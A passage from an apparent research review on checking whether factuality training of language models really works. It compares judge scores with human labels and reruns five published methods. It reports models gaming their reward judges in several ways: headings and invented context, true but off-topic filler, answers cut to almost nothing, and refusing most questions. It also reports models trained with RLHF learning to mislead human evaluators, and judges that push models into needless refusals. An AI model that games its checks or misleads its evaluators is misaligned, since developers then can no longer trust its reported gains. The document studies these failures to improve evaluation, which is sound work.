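Su had GPT-4o grade the affected model's answers five times, and the share judged correct stayed between 32% and 34%. This narrow range rules out random variation, but asking the same judge again would not reveal a mistake it makes every time.

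The affected model had started writing headings, bullet points and invented sections labelled "Key context". To test whether the format mattered, Su had GPT-4o and then GPT-5 restructure the untrained model's responses without changing the answers. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3% with GPT-4o and 20.0% with GPT-5. The rewriting models might have added correct answers, and a string match on the rewritten text would have ruled that out. Even if they added none, the rise of 12 to 15 points is only about half of the 26 points that the affected model gained, so the invented context probably contributed to its gain.

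This test is useful because a developer can run it before training. The judge would have looked safe on labelled answers from the untrained model, with one false acceptance in 138, but reformatting those answers would have revealed the weakness. Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, from 58 studies of faulty reward checks, that the damage depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger an error than on how common the error is at the start. They also cite experiments in which some random seeds led to collapse and others did not, so a single run without collapse is weak reassurance.

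Su replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the problem since. That is encouraging, but of the original 16 runs, 12 used GPT-4o's grades as a reward, and only one of those went wrong. If that were the true rate, there would be about a 35% chance that another 12 runs would all be clean even with the old prompt. Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a model that gradually exploited it would appear to be improving.

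### Judges that overrate what they don't know

Some judge errors come from the judge's training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that predict a factuality score without looking anything up. They found that when a fine-tuned model is given unfamiliar material, it makes a kind of blind guess that mirrors the labels of the unfamiliar examples in its training data.

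They built two reward models on Llama 2 7B, using FActScore to label the examples with +2 for every true fact and −3 for every false one. Under that scheme, a claim with probability q of being true has an expected reward of

$$2q - 3(1-q) = 5q - 3,$$

so it pays to include a claim only if q is above 0.6. A claim with a 40% chance of being true should cost the model 1 point on average. If the reward model puts the chance at 80%, the same claim earns 1 point, and training encourages the model to make more like it.

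The standard reward model learned from biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 has learned many facts that Llama 2 7B hasn't, so the training data included unfamiliar claims with high scores, and the reward model came to overrate unfamiliar claims in general. The conservative reward model learned from Llama 2 7B's own writing. Most of what Llama 2 7B wrote about unfamiliar subjects was false, so unfamiliar claims mostly had low scores.

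| Share of facts that FActScore accepted | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47% | 45% |
| Standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two trained models wrote about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model did better because it wrote fewer false ones. Because FActScore both labelled the reward models' data and scored the results, any weakness in it could have inflated the gains. The comparison between the two reward models is safer, since FActScore labelled the data for both.

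Training against a judge can also make models too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the judge used in training rated such answers as doubtful. Using a jury of several judges did not remove the problem. This is a judge error in s rather than f, and a precision score that leaves out refusals would not show it.

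### Matching the check to the cause

| Case | Cause | A check that exposes it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, rewards without relevance | Missing criterion | Comparing whole answers | Relabelling the claims |
| Pham and colleagues, plain GRPO | Missing criterion | Length, copying and exact match | A second entailment judge |
| Su, the HotpotQA-only run | Judge error | Matching against the reference | Repeating the same judge |
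| Kang and colleagues, standard reward model | Judge error | Labels split by how obscure the subject is | Labels on familiar subjects only |

Developers can't always identify the cause from the model's behaviour. When Pham and colleagues saw copying, the cause was a criterion missing from the reward, because the passages did support most of the copied sentences. However, Godbole and Jia found that entailment judges often miss unsupported claims that share much of the source's wording, and a model that exploited this would also appear to copy. To tell the two causes apart, annotators have to answer the judge's question about the same sentences. If they reject what the judge accepted, the developer needs a better judge. If they agree with the judge, the developer has to change the reward, because a better judge will only reward the same bad answers more reliably.

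Annotators who only label claims would have approved of the answer about Leon Wildes. They also need to see the user's question and the whole answer, preferably beside the untrained model's answer and without knowing which is which. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to make this kind of comparison, and Mahmoud and colleagues' panel also made one when it judged without rubrics. But formatting can sway a language model's preferences too, as Su's case shows.

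## Human annotation before and after training

The most direct way to check a gain in a judge's score is to have people label outputs from both the old model and the new one, under the same instructions, and compare the gain in their labels with the judge's. Most of the studies described so far did not do all of this. Chen and colleagues had no human labels, and the experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had labelled other models' answers. Two studies from 2023 published both human and judge scores for models with and without training against a judge, one on biographies and medical answers and the other on news summaries.

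### The FactTune check

FactTune used FActScore both to train the model and to measure the result. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used Llama-1-7B to generate ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people. For each of 150 medical conditions, they also generated six answers to each of six questions. GPT-3.5 split the responses into claims, and a small Llama model checked the claims against Wikipedia. Any two responses to the same prompt with different scores became a DPO pair, which produced up to about 13,000 pairs for each task. For comparison, the team fine-tuned a copy of the model on all the sampled responses.

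Since the same judge was used for both training and evaluation, Tian and colleagues hired people through Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, to check the two models. Each rater received a prompt, a response and the title of the Wikipedia article to use. The rater counted all the facts in the response and then the incorrect ones, and the human score is the share of facts that were correct. Raters earned about $16 to $18 an hour. Tian and colleagues don't report how many raters took part, how many responses they checked or how often they agreed.

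| Task | Scored by | Comparison model | FactTune | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2 | 84.6 | 26.4 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9 | 92.1 | 25.2 |
| Medical answers | People | 66.2 | 83.8 | 17.6 |
| Medical answers | FActScore | 53.4 | 80.6 | 27.2 |

On biographies, FActScore and human annotation show nearly the same gain. FActScore overrated the comparison model by 8.7 points and the trained model by 7.5, so it understated the improvement by only 1.2 points. On medical answers, it underrated the comparison model by 12.8 points and the trained model by 3.2, so it overstated the improvement by 9.6 points.

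Tian and colleagues conclude that their models do not suffer from "extreme reward overoptimization", and the qualifier "extreme" is appropriate. Human annotators found a large improvement on both tasks, which rules out the kind of collapse that Su and Wang observed. There could still be a milder problem on the medical task, where human annotation did not confirm about a third of the gain measured by the judge.

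In the paper's main results, the average biography went from 13.8 correct and 12.2 incorrect facts to 14.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect, by FActScore's count. On that count, the model didn't raise its score by giving fewer correct facts. Tian and colleagues published only the ratio of the human counts, so there is no human measure of how much detail the biographies contained. The trained model still made some errors. For example, its sample biography of Greta Gerwig wrongly credits her with a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, a film she wrote and directed.

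As another check, GPT-4 counted the errors in each response, and its average counts correlated closely with FActScore's. But the correlation doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have measured a gain of the same size.

A second version of FactTune is a more useful control because it wasn't trained on FActScore. The team turned each claim into a question, had Llama-1-7B answer it 20 times and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. In the main results, this version still raised FActScore on biographies from 56.8 to 78.3, compared with 81.2 for the version trained on FActScore. Most of the gain on biographies therefore didn't depend on training against FActScore. On medical answers, the second version gained 1.2 points and the FActScore-trained version gained 7.7. The FActScore-trained version could have gained more because it exploited FActScore or because its training signal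 was more informative.

### What happened on the medical answers

Tian and colleagues report two different FActScore gains for the same two Llama-1 models on medical answers. In the main results, the models score 63.0 and 70.7, a gain of 7.7 points. In the table with the human scores, they score 53.4 and 80.6, a gain of 27.2. They don't explain the discrepancy. The human gain of 17.6 points is either well below the judge's gain or more than twice as large, depending on which table is used.

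The main results count a medical fact as correct only if it is relevant to the question. That rule can only lower a score, yet the comparison model scores higher in the main results, so the two tables are probably based on different sets of responses. Nearly all the average fact counts in the main results are multiples of 1/32, so each probably comes from 32 responses. If precision varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.2, a gain measured on 32 responses from each model has a standard error of 5 points. Two such measurements would rarely differ by 19.5 points, so the human check may have used fewer responses or a slightly different procedure.

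If people and FActScore rated the same responses, an unlucky sample would have moved both scores in the same direction, so the 9.6-point difference needs another explanation as well. The most likely one is that FActScore rejected fewer true claims after training. It must have rejected at least 19 of every 100 facts that people didn't mark as incorrect before training, and at least 4 of every 100 afterwards. FActScore rejects any claim that the Wikipedia article doesn't support, whereas the raters counted only incorrect facts, and Wikipedia's article on a condition often leaves out sound medical advice. A model trained on FActScore would learn to keep to what the article covers. This would raise the judge's true-acceptance rate, s, and therefore the model's score, even if no more of its claims were true.

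Rater error could also account for the difference. Labeling errors shrink a measured gain, and lay raters probably make more mistakes on medical claims than on dates and birthplaces. If FActScore were perfect, raters with a balanced accuracy of 82% would have measured a true gain of 27.2 points as 17.6. If FActScore's own s − f were 0.7, a balanced accuracy of about 73% would explain the difference. Both figures are plausible. The raters also divided the text into facts themselves, and may have done so differently from GPT-3.5.

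Unlike the published averages, labels on individual claims would distinguish between these explanations, because they would show whether the judge had changed how it treated true claims, false ones or neither.

### Summaries trained on an entailment judge

FactTune's training pairs all came from the starting model. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) instead used online reinforcement learning, which gives a model more opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

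Their model was an 11-billion-parameter T5 that wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. Another T5 of the same size served as the judge and estimated the probability that the article entailed the summary. The reward combined the logarithm of that probability with a KL penalty. The team trained one model with a light penalty and a second with a penalty twice as heavy. The second model also sampled its summaries at a lower temperature. In a third approach, they used the judge only to filter the ordinary training data, removing 40% of it, and trained without reinforcement learning.

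The human score is based on 100 summaries from each model. Three raters from a pool of 11 read each summary and answered yes or no to whether the article supported everything in it. They were told to answer no for even a slight deviation. The margins in the table are the published 95% confidence intervals. Q² is a held-out metric that generates questions from a summary and compares the summary's answers with the article's.

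| Training | Judge score | Q² | Human score | Judge-human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 41.1 | 27.3 ± 5.0 | 36.6 |
| Ordinary, filtered data | 74.5 | 43.0 | 31.3 ± 5.2 | 43.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, heavier penalty | 83.2 | 48.4 | 39.0 ± 5.5 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, light penalty | 94.7 | 54.8 | 56.6 ± 5.6 | 38.1 |

The judge accepted more than twice as many of the ordinary model's summaries as the raters did. Part of that gap comes from the raters' strict instructions. The raters accepted only 23.6% of the reference summaries, which were the BBC's own opening sentences, because those sentences often contain details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The gain depends on how much the gap changed.

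With the light penalty, the judge score rose by 31 points and the human score by 29. With the heavier penalty, they rose by 19 and 12 points. Filtering raised the judge score by 11 points and the human score by 4. The gap between the two scores therefore widened by between 1 and 2 points with the light penalty, and by about 7 with both the heavier penalty and filtering.

The confidence intervals are too wide to treat those 7 points as established. The published interval for the human gain under the heavier penalty runs from 4 to 19 points, and the judge's gain is right at the upper end. But the published intervals treat the three ratings of each summary as independent, which they are not. Given how often the raters agreed, realistic intervals would be about a third wider, and the judge's gain would then fall inside. The judge scores also cover the whole test set, while the human scores cover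 100 articles from it. The gain from filtering could be zero, and only the light-penalty model has a human gain large enough to be beyond doubt.

This model also moved furthest from its starting point, so exploitation should have been worst in its case, but there is no sign of that in the gap.

### A steady gap with a rising error rate

If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, the gap should have narrowed as the summaries improved, but it didn't. If we assume for simplicity that the judge accepted every summary the raters accepted, every 100 summaries fall into three groups.

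| Training | Judge rejects | Judge accepts, raters reject | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36 | 37 | 27 |
| Ordinary, filtered data | 25 | 43 | 31 |
| Reinforcement learning, heavier penalty | 17 | 44 | 39 |
| Reinforcement learning, light penalty | 5 | 38 | 57 |

The judge accepted at least 37 of the 73 summaries by the ordinary model that the raters rejected, a false-acceptance rate of about 50%. For the light-penalty model, it accepted at least 38 of 43, or 88%. The minimum rates for the two models in between are 63% and 72%. The true rates would be higher if the judge also rejected some good summaries. The rate could have been 88% for the ordinary model too only if the judge had rejected nearly every good summary that model wrote.

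On these figures, f rose mainly because nearly all the detectable errors disappeared. Training almost emptied the group of summaries that the judge rejected, and the number of good summaries grew by about as much. The errors that the judge couldn't detect (the middle column) barely changed in number between the first row and the last, and they now make up most of the errors. The totals don't show what happened to individual summaries, so some may have gone from a detectable error to an undetectable one while others improved.

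Roit and colleagues' error analysis fits this account. By majority vote, the raters found unsupported content in 39 of the light-penalty model's 100 summaries. In 28 of those, it was a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title that the article didn't mention. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, which the team believed was correct but the article never stated. The judge had accepted most of these 28. The team suspects it was relying on background knowledge, and acknowledges that training can't fix errors the judge doesn't detect.

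This judge rejected only 5 of every 100 summaries from the light-penalty model, while people rejected 43. Its score could have risen by at most 5 more points, so it would have given a developer almost no signal about the remaining errors.

### Copying, length and the held-out metric

Q² ranked the four models in the same order as the raters did. It rose by about 14 points with the light penalty, 7 with the heavier one and 2 with filtering, roughly half of the human gain each time. The training judge's gain ranged from about the same as the human gain to more than two and a half times as large. The steady ratio between the Q² and human gains may be luck, because there were only three comparisons, with wide margins of error. Still, anyone who looked at Q² would have suspected that filtering achieved much less than the judge's 11-point gain implied.

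Roit and colleagues also measured how much the summaries borrowed from the articles. Under the light penalty, the share of a summary's words that also appeared in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%. A measure close to the average length of copied passages rose from 0.79 to 0.98 words. The team reads the first change as a sign of fewer invented details and the second as evidence that the model didn't resort to copying. The model does seem to have avoided wholesale copying, since two earlier systems designed for factual summaries had higher length scores of 1.21 and 1.42. But shared wording did increase, and Godbole and Jia found that entailment judges miss more errors when summaries share more wording with their sources, so the human labels are needed to make the benign reading credible here.

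The summaries also became shorter, falling from 21.7 words and punctuation marks to 17.7. The team examined 60 cases from the heavier-penalty run in which the judge's decision on a summary flipped during training. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a vaguer one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts.

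The raters didn't penalise this. They judged that 78.0% of the light-penalty model's summaries captured the article's main idea, up from 61.6%, and that 61.0% were concise, up from 35.0%. Leaving out the landing site may well improve a one-sentence summary. However, the raters answered only four questions, on comprehensibility, support, main idea and conciseness, and none covered whether a useful detail was missing. Raters answering the same questions about biographies would have favoured the two-claim reply about Marta Velden.

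When the team tried the heavier-penalty settings on a T5 with 220 million parameters, the model raised its entailment score by writing summaries half as long as the reference. A word count was enough to detect this. The raters later scored a separate, more successful version of the small model, so the failed run has no human score.

### How far people can serve as the standard

Both studies treat the human score as the truth, but raters make mistakes too. In Roit and colleagues' study, all three raters agreed 60% of the time on whether a summary was supported. Any two raters therefore agreed 73% of the time on average, the same as in Gehrmann's study. If raters erred independently, each would have been right about 84% of the time.

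At that accuracy, a measured gain of 29 points would mean a true gain of about 43. Even after this correction to the human scores, the judge's minimum false-acceptance rate rises from 57% to 87%.

Steady rater error is therefore manageable. It would be worse if training a model made people easier to fool. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a model that imitates people's ratings.

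The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In one, a Llama-2-7B model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the other, a seven-billion-parameter coding model wrote short programs, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark.

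For the question task, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models, one based on human ratings of such arguments and one on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate their evaluators' habit of running a few simple ones. The evaluators were 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, plus ten students with programming experience. For 250 questions per task, they assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had written them, and they earned more for correct decisions. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

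| Task and reward | Human approval | Wrong outputs approved | Evaluations in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in every setting, while correctness barely changed. The "wrong outputs approved" column is the human equivalent of f, measured on questions that both models got wrong, so easier questions can't explain the increase. Under the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They used the full three minutes for both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort is an unlikely cause. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the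 model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

A developer who treated these evaluators as the standard would have confirmed three gains that weren't real. The risk to a factuality check depends on what the training rewarded. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the rewards imitated people's judgements or their testing habits, so mistakes that earned a high reward were likely to mislead the evaluators too. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the model's mistakes misled people far less often. A factuality judge that looks up each claim should be closer to a correctness reward, but one that gives credit for a confident tone or a plausible detail would push the model towards errors that people also miss.

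The evaluators also worked under harder conditions than most fact-checkers. Three minutes is little time for a 5,000-token passage, whereas Tian and colleagues cite about nine minutes for a professional to check one short biography. FactTune's raters had the right article and judged single facts, and Roit's raters checked one sentence against one news story. Neither paper reports how long the raters spent.

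The numbers from Wen and colleagues can still help test whether rater error explains FactTune's 26.4-point gain on biographies. Suppose that the raters accepted all true facts and, before training, 41% of false ones. For rater error to explain the entire gain, they would have had to accept 78% of false facts after training, an increase of 37 points. The largest increase that Wen and colleagues found was 24 points. With that increase, the true gain would still be about 27 points, because raters who miss errors also understate real improvement, which here offsets the inflation from accepting more false facts after training. The gain on biographies is therefore hard to dismiss as rater error.

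### What OpenAI reports about its graders

Companies that release large models publish system cards, which describe how they tested each model. OpenAI's cards include factuality results from language-model graders. The GPT-5 card also reports a check of the grader's judgments against human judgments.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that extracted claims from responses to typical ChatGPT prompts and checked them for errors. People independently judged whether claims it had extracted were correct, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand, the grader tended to be the one that had correctly identified an error. By the grader's count, the share of claims with an error was 26% smaller for GPT-5's fast model than for GPT-4o, and 65% smaller for its reasoning model than for o3.

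Inspecting the disagreements is good practice, and Wen and colleagues' findings about hurried evaluators make it plausible that a grader with a search engine catches errors that people miss. But inspecting only disagreements can't reveal false claims that both the grader and the people accepted. The 75% agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. If people accepted 90 of every 100 claims, a grader that accepted everything would agree with them 90% of the time.

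The card's section on hallucinations doesn't say whether the claims people assessed came from GPT-5, an older model or both, and it gives no sample size. The source of the claims matters for re-validation because a single agreement figure can't show whether the grader was equally accurate on the old and new models. Suppose the grader found errors in 12 of every 100 claims by o3. A 65% reduction would leave about 4, a difference of 8 claims in 100. The grader and the people disagreed on 25 in 100. If those disagreements were spread unevenly between the models, they could account for a good part of the improvement or hide a larger one. The card also doesn't say whether OpenAI used this grader, or one like it, as a reward in training.

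OpenAI ran another test on public factuality prompts, with o3 as the grader. Using a browsing tool, o3 checked its own claims and those of GPT-5's reasoning model, and found more than five times as many errors in its own. OpenAI mentions no human check of this grader in the section. If o3 tended to accept its own mistakes, as the judges in Kim and colleagues' study did, it would have undercounted them, and the true improvement would be larger than reported.

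For GPT-5.2, OpenAI again used a grader with web access on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a harder set of conversations, in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. It reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. For example, if 5% of claims are wrong, a response with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing an error, as does a response with 25 claims if 4% are wrong. The card's section on these results doesn't mention checking the grader against people.

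Another part of the GPT-5.5 card is more relevant to whether a grader's errors differ between models. On typical ChatGPT prompts, an automatic classifier found more "fabricated facts" from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations causes false alarms, which may affect the two models differently, and promises to investigate.

The suspicion of false alarms may well be right, but grader errors could also explain favourable results. The cards contain several cases in which a poor score prompted a closer look. For example, OpenAI attributed GPT-5.2's failures on a test with images related to self-harm to grader errors, and traced a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content to translation requests that didn't break its rules. If a developer looks for grader errors mainly when a new model scores badly, it will correct the errors that lower the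 model's score and keep the ones that raise it. OpenAI could have tested both the suspected false alarms and the 23% improvement by having people label equal samples from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

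## An independent reproduction of five training methods

Most of the teams described so far measured the gains of their own methods. Amatya and colleagues instead reran five factuality training methods published by other teams. They first rebuilt each method in close to its original setup, then compared all five on a common benchmark. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, and no method improved substantially on the untrained model on the benchmark.

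### What each method rewards

In FLAME, Lin and colleagues first use supervised training to teach the model to imitate example answers. For factual questions, the model writes the examples itself, because training on unfamiliar text can encourage it to make things up. They then apply DPO to pairs of answers, ranked by claim precision for factual questions and by a general instruction-following reward for the rest.

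*FactAlign* (2024) uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good-or-bad label for each response rather than a preference pair. A response counts as good if its F1@100, measured by SAFE, is above the model's own average. A second part of the loss applies similar labels to single sentences.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained models that reason before answering short questions. Their GRPO reward is the sum of three terms: one point for the right format, the share of facts in the reasoning that an external source supports, and a score for the answer. The answer score is +2 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong and +1 if the model declines. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for attempting an answer is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. On this term alone, an attempt therefore scores higher than declining, on average, only if p is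 above two-thirds.

Amatya and colleagues use the name FactGRPO for the method of Chen and colleagues. They reran its main version, which rewards precision and adds a bonus of 0.1 for relevance.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the last of the five, also trains on short questions. It samples six answers to each training question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and whether it answers consistently. It then writes this estimate into the prompt and trains the model with PPO. The reward is a value between −2 and +2 that depends on the estimate, plus 1 if the answer is right. In the published formula, this value depends only on the question, so it is the same for every answer the model might give. A refusal therefore earns no more than a wrong answer, although the aim was partly to teach the model to decline what it doesn't know.

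### The reruns in the original setups

| Method | Measure | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore, standard training → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Share of attempted SimpleQA questions answered correctly | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
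| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FactGRPO | Alpaca-Fact precision | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| FAITH | Average precision gain from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In the rerun, FLAME's advantage in factuality over standard DPO was about half its published size. Most of that advantage came from standard DPO lowering the comparison model's biography score from 53.9 to 51.6. FLAME's final score of 54.2 was only 0.3 points above that of a model with ordinary supervised training alone. FLAME's DPO stage, which used the factuality judge, slightly lowered the score in the rerun (54.6 to 54.2), as it had in the original (49.5 to 47.9). Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness, but they had to replace the unreleased reward models and a retired GPT-4 judge.

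FactAlign gave the most encouraging result. Amatya and colleagues scored its released model and the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct together on 190 prompts. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2). Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per response and supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4, so shorter responses can't explain the gain. The gain also held when a Wikipedia index replaced web search as the evidence. However, SAFE both supplied the training labels and measured this gain, and nobody labelled the outputs by hand. The failed retraining used a smaller model and left out a set of general preference data. FactAlign's own test without that data had also shown a loss of 0.4 points.

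KnowRL was fragile. Four of Amatya and colleagues' five KnowRL runs ended with the model refusing about 97% or more of the questions, which is expected under the two-thirds threshold when a model is usually wrong. The run that avoided this used the supervised stage and the low learning rate given in the KnowRL paper. The released code sets a learning rate ten times higher.

For FactGRPO, Amatya and colleagues ran 400 reinforcement-learning steps, about a tenth of the original number. They also trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the model's own weights frozen. They say the result therefore reflects a tenth of the training rather than the method itself.

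The missing steps can't be the whole explanation, because the rerun lost about ten points of improvement before reinforcement learning began. In Chen and colleagues' original experiments, the supervised stage alone raised precision from 25.9 to 36.5 on biographies and from 60.2 to 70.1 on AlpacaFact. Amatya and colleagues used the same released examples for this stage and gained nothing on either set. The adapter might explain the difference, and so might the evaluation. The rerun tested biographies of more people, and the untrained model already scored ten points higher on them than in the original.

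FAITH's PPO stage added little even in the original experiments. On Llama-3-8B, Dong and colleagues' full system beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 10 points of precision, averaged over four datasets. Their published scores attribute 8.2 of those points to a supervised stage with the knowledge estimate in the prompt, 1.2 to PPO and 0.6 to a final retrieval stage. The rerun omitted the retrieval stage, and its model almost never refused, even though the rerun's own estimates marked 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset.

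### Five methods on one model

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, again using LoRA adapters. The long answers were biographies and responses to the fact-seeking Alpaca-Fact prompts, and VeriScore checked each claim in them against ten web search results. GPT-4o graded the short answers. The table shows the results on 490 biographies. The last two columns exclude claims that a language model judged not to address the prompt.

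| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

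Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant across the whole benchmark. FAITH raised precision on relevant claims, and FactGRPO raised the score in the last column by 1.7 points.

FAITH has the highest precision in the table because the model wrote almost nothing. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. The supervised stage had taught it to imitate short reference answers to quiz questions, and PPO didn't change that. The problem is obvious from its F1@20 score. Amatya and colleagues argue that long answers are within FAITH's scope because Dong and colleagues present it as a general method. That seems harsh, since they define their task as giving short answers to factual questions.

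The short-answer results show why refusals have to be counted. The first three columns are for 1,000 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those attempted | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 17.1% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 18.0% | 40.3% |
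| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% | 17.0% |

FLAME's accuracy on attempted questions rose 3.4 points, though it gave two fewer right answers. FactGRPO attempted far more questions, gave 18 more right answers and more than tripled its wrong ones. FactGRPO nevertheless ranks first on a combined score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones.

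The differences of a point or two on TruthfulQA are too small to interpret. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) tested ways of improving truthfulness without retraining the model. Sun calculated that a comparison on the same 817 questions would reliably detect only differences of 4.8 points or more, so FactAlign's 1.9-point rise could be a small real gain or chance variation.

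### A score that nearly tripled with fewer right answers

KnowRL's released model is a more extreme case of a score rising because the model refuses more questions. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 SimpleQA questions, using the original protocol. The model it was trained from attempted 449 and got nine right, or 2.0% of its attempts. The trained model attempted 35 and got two right, or 5.7%. With so few attempts, its true accuracy on the questions it attempts could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

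A table in KnowRL itself shows a milder version of the same change. On 300 SimpleQA questions, refusals by one of the two models rose from 20% to 41% and wrong answers fell from 78% to 58%. Right answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions both times. Ren and colleagues set out to teach the model to admit ignorance, and a user is better off with a refusal than with a false answer. But a report that gave only accuracy on attempted questions would hide that the number of right answers did not change.

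### True claims about something else

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model from the first FactGRPO rerun replied that it had no information on him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. The precision part of its reward was 0.93, which matches 13 supported claims out of 13 (13/14). If the model had only admitted ignorance, it would have scored zero because its answer would have contained no claims. The relevance bonus can't correct this because it adds at most 0.1, so an on-topic biography with the full bonus would still need a precision score above 0.83 to receive a higher reward.

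That first run left out the relevance bonus by mistake. A second run included it, but the reward for its biographies still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which Amatya and colleagues call filler.

Removing irrelevant claims, or filler, lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for every model that answered at length. Amatya and colleagues describe FactGRPO's filler as reward hacking. The reward favours filler, but their figures don't show that training increased it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, at the bottom of the range for models that wrote long answers. Removing it lowered precision on biographies by 4.1 points for FactGRPO, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, the drop was slightly larger for FactGRPO, at 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The model already wrote filler before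 training, and a tenth of the published training may have been too little to make it write more.

### How much the measuring choices matter

Amatya and colleagues conclude that several evaluation choices changed the scores more than any training method did. A choice that shifts every model's score equally does not change how the models compare, so the effect on the comparison needs its own column.

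| Choice | Effect on a score | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Web search or Wikipedia as evidence | Biography precision about 20 points lower with Wikipedia | FactGRPO moves from just below the untrained model to significantly above it |
| Answers without claims count as zero or drop out | FAITH's Alpaca-Fact precision is 0.101 or 0.781 | FAITH moves from last place to a higher precision than any other model's published figure |
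| K = 5 or K = 29 | The untrained model's biography F1@K is 0.442 or 0.331 | The order of the long-answer models stays the same |
| GPT-4o or GPT-OSS-120B grades short answers | Up to a third of TruthfulQA labels change | The large falls remain, and the other models stay within 2 points of the untrained one |

The source of evidence matters most because it can change the conclusion about a method. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported. FactGRPO's biographies showed a significant gain when checked against Wikipedia but no significant gain when checked with web search.

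FAITH's two precision scores on Alpaca-Fact imply that only about 32 of its 248 answers contained any claims. The higher score is accurate for those 32 answers but does not cover the other 216.

The choice of K can determine whether a small gain is significant. Amatya and colleagues set K to 20 for biographies. Adding the second FactGRPO run to the pool of models would have raised the median number of claims, and therefore K, to 23, and FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain is no longer significant at that value. The K of 5 came from a pool that included five versions of FAITH, whose answers are very short.

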